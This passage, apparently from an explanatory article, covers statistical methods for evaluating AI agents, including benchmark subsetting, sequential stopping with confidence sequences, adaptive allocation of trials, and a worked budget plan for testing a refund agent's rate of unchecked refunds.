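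The choice of conditions also affects these shares. Of the 78 pairs of agents on SWE-bench Verified, 54 differed by more than 10 points. A quarter of the tasks should be enough to separate most of those pairs, so close scores alone can't explain the 94%. Huang links that figure partly to repository coverage. On SWE-bench Lite, requiring one fewer task from each repository made 75% of the tasks sufficient. Asking whether one agent led by more than 10 points, instead of whether it led at all, reduced the share to 35%.

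Running the cheapest tasks first is a false economy. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost, but it never adequately covered the three kinds of customer service. In four of the five comparisons where one agent really led by more than 5 points, this method did not detect the lead.

The study's percentages measure agreement with a completed benchmark, not performance on new tasks. An evaluator can't know in advance whether a new benchmark will behave like AppWorld or like SWE-bench.

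### Checking the results along the way

The company could also spend its budget in stages and stop as soon as policy A is significantly safer than policy B. With the usual tests, this produces far too many false alarms. If the two policies are equally safe, one test at the end has a 5% chance of finding a difference, but testing after each of ten equal batches has a 19% chance of finding one at some point. Each extra test is another chance of a false alarm, and the company stops at the first one without seeing whether the next batch would have reversed it. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good models that an evaluator checked 200 times. Two standard methods gave a wrong ranking in 30% to 51% of the simulations, compared with under 4% when the evaluator checked only once, at a planned time.

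One remedy is to plan a small number of checks and use a stricter significance level for each. With two equally spaced checks, testing at the 2.9% level each time keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval holds only at a sample size chosen beforehand. An evaluator who wants to check the results at any time can instead use a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each trial. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true value, so the evaluator can stop whenever the current interval is good enough.

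*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction. It divides the permitted error of δ = 5% among all possible stopping points, giving 6δ/(π²n²) to the interval after n trials. These shares add up to 5% because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. The margin after n independent trials is

√( ln(2/δ_n) / 2n ), with δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²)

After 600 independent trials, this margin is 12 points, compared with 4 points for an ordinary interval at a rate of 50%. The company would have to treat each conversation as one observation, so with 36 conversations the margin would be 40 points. More refined sequences give narrower margins, but for a suite this small, one or two planned checks are more practical.

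Stopping at different times for different models can greatly shorten a large evaluation. *Rank Confidence Sequences* used recorded results for 395 models to determine which were in the top three on MMLU. Testing could stop early for most models because they were clearly too weak, so the whole procedure needed only 6.2% of the full evaluation.

Another approach is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, regardless of which policy is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a UK AISI tool that stops repeating a scenario once its Bayesian interval is narrow enough, and applies the same rule to whole groups of scenarios. It can also stop when further trials barely narrow the interval. In nine tests with about 2,000 planned trials each, the tool would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials, and the scores differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.6 points.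 Savings were smallest for scores in the middle of the scale. However, even the full runs may give imprecise estimates of scores on new scenarios.

Stopping once the estimate looks precise enough is risky when failures are rare, because a few trials without a failure can make an interval near zero look narrow. When the estimated rate is below 1%, Pilditch's tool multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop. None of the nine tests had a rate that low, though he examined this safeguard separately. The scenarios must also come in random order, because the tool may stop before it reaches the hard ones if the easy ones come first.

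### Giving more trials to close rivals and uncertain cells

Once some results are in, the company could stop testing a policy that is clearly worse and use the money to tell the best two apart. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, simulated this with human ratings from 37 translation contests, averaging 15 systems and 570 texts each. Every system started with five texts. Each system's chance of receiving the next rating was then proportional to 1 divided by its current rank, so the leader was twice as likely as the runner-up to receive it. On a measure of ranking accuracy that gives most weight to the top systems, this method averaged 0.951, compared with 0.924 for equal allocation.

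The gain depended on the order of the texts. When easy texts came first, systems with few ratings had been tested mainly on easy texts, so their averages were too high and the score fell to 0.849, below the 0.873 for equal allocation. Zouhar and colleagues corrected much of this bias by modeling each rating as the sum of a system's quality and a text's difficulty, then using the model to fill in the missing ratings, which raised the score to 0.903. The company can avoid the problem by running conversations in random order, or by giving every batch in full to every policy still in the test.

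Evaluators can also assign more trials to the groups of scenarios whose results vary most. The standard rule, Neyman allocation, makes the number of trials in a group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its results. In a variant of Huang's experiment that used this rule, 75% of SWE-bench Lite was enough to decide which agent scored higher. But the variant took the standard deviations from the completed benchmark, and in practice an evaluator would have to estimate them from a pilot or earlier results.

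Choosing where to run more trials based on early results can bias the averages, even if the scenarios come in random order. Suppose the company runs each cell twice, stops if neither trial has an unchecked refund, and otherwise runs eight more trials. If every cell has a true rate of 20%, each has a 64% chance of passing both trials and being recorded as zero. The extra trials pull the other cells' high early results back towards 20%, but the cells recorded as zero get no more trials to correct them, so the average recorded rate is about 10%. The company should calculate its overall rate from the first two trials of every cell and use the extra trials only to study the cells where it found unchecked refunds.

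### A budget for the refund suite

Suppose each trial of the company's agent costs $0.50 and each new conversation costs $20. The original plan of 2,400 trials would cost $1,200, not counting the 12 existing conversations. The company wants to spend the same $1,200 better. It has two goals: to estimate policy A's rate of unchecked refunds among customers in general, and to find out whether A is safer than B. It drew its 12 conversations at random from last year's refund requests and will draw any new ones the same way.

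The company begins with a pilot of two trials per cell, which is 12 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 480 trials and costs $240. Each policy gets ten trials of each conversation, two in each wording. Suppose the pilot gives the same estimates as before for each policy, σ_b² = 0.075 and σ_w² = 0.175, again treating the wordings as interchangeable. The 12 differences between A and B have a variance of 0.041. Chance variation between trials accounts for (0.175 + 0.175)/10 = 0.035 of this, leaving σ_d² = 0.006. With only 12 conversations, the estimate of σ_d² is very uncertain, and the true value could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.08.

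One more trial of a conversation with all four policies costs $2, so a conversation costs as much as ten such repetitions. For policy A's rate, R* is √(2.33 × 10) ≈ 5. For the difference between A and B, it is about 24 if σ_d² is 0.006 and about 8 if σ_d² is 0.05. The company therefore compares several plans that each cost $1,200 including the pilot. The last three columns give standard errors in percentage points:

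| Conversations | Trials of each, per policy | Total trials | Policy A's rate | B − A if σ_d² = 0.006 | B − A if σ_d² = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50 | 2,400 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 6.9 |
| 24 | 20 | 1,920 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| 36 | 10 | 1,440 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 44 | 5 (10 for the original 12) | 1,120 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

The plan with 36 conversations is the best choice because it has the best or nearly the best figure in every column and does not depend on the uncertain value of σ_d². The company already has the pilot's trials of the first 12 conversations. The 24 new conversations cost $20 each to make and $20 each to run, which uses the remaining $960. This plan has 960 fewer trials than the original plan but reduces the standard error of policy A's rate by more than a third.

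The new plan can detect a difference between A and B of about 9 points in the favourable case and 14 in the other. Detecting a 5-point difference would require about 74 conversations with 20 trials each per policy, even in the favourable case, and cost about $4,200. The company should know this before it starts, so it can raise the budget or accept that the test will not settle whether a small difference exists.

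Two trials per cell give almost no information about individual cells. If the company also wants to find the most dangerous situations, it can create three fewer new conversations and spend the $120 saved on 20 fresh trials of each of the 12 worst pairings of conversation and policy. Having fewer conversations raises the standard error of policy A's rate only from 5.1 to 5.3 points.

If the pilot had shown no unchecked refunds, both variance estimates would be zero and R* would be undefined. The company should then run new conversations once with each policy, as the limits for clean results showed. At $22 each, the remaining $960 would pay for 43 of them, bringing the total to 55. If policy A made no unchecked refunds in any of the 55, the company could rule out a rate above about 5% among customers in general.
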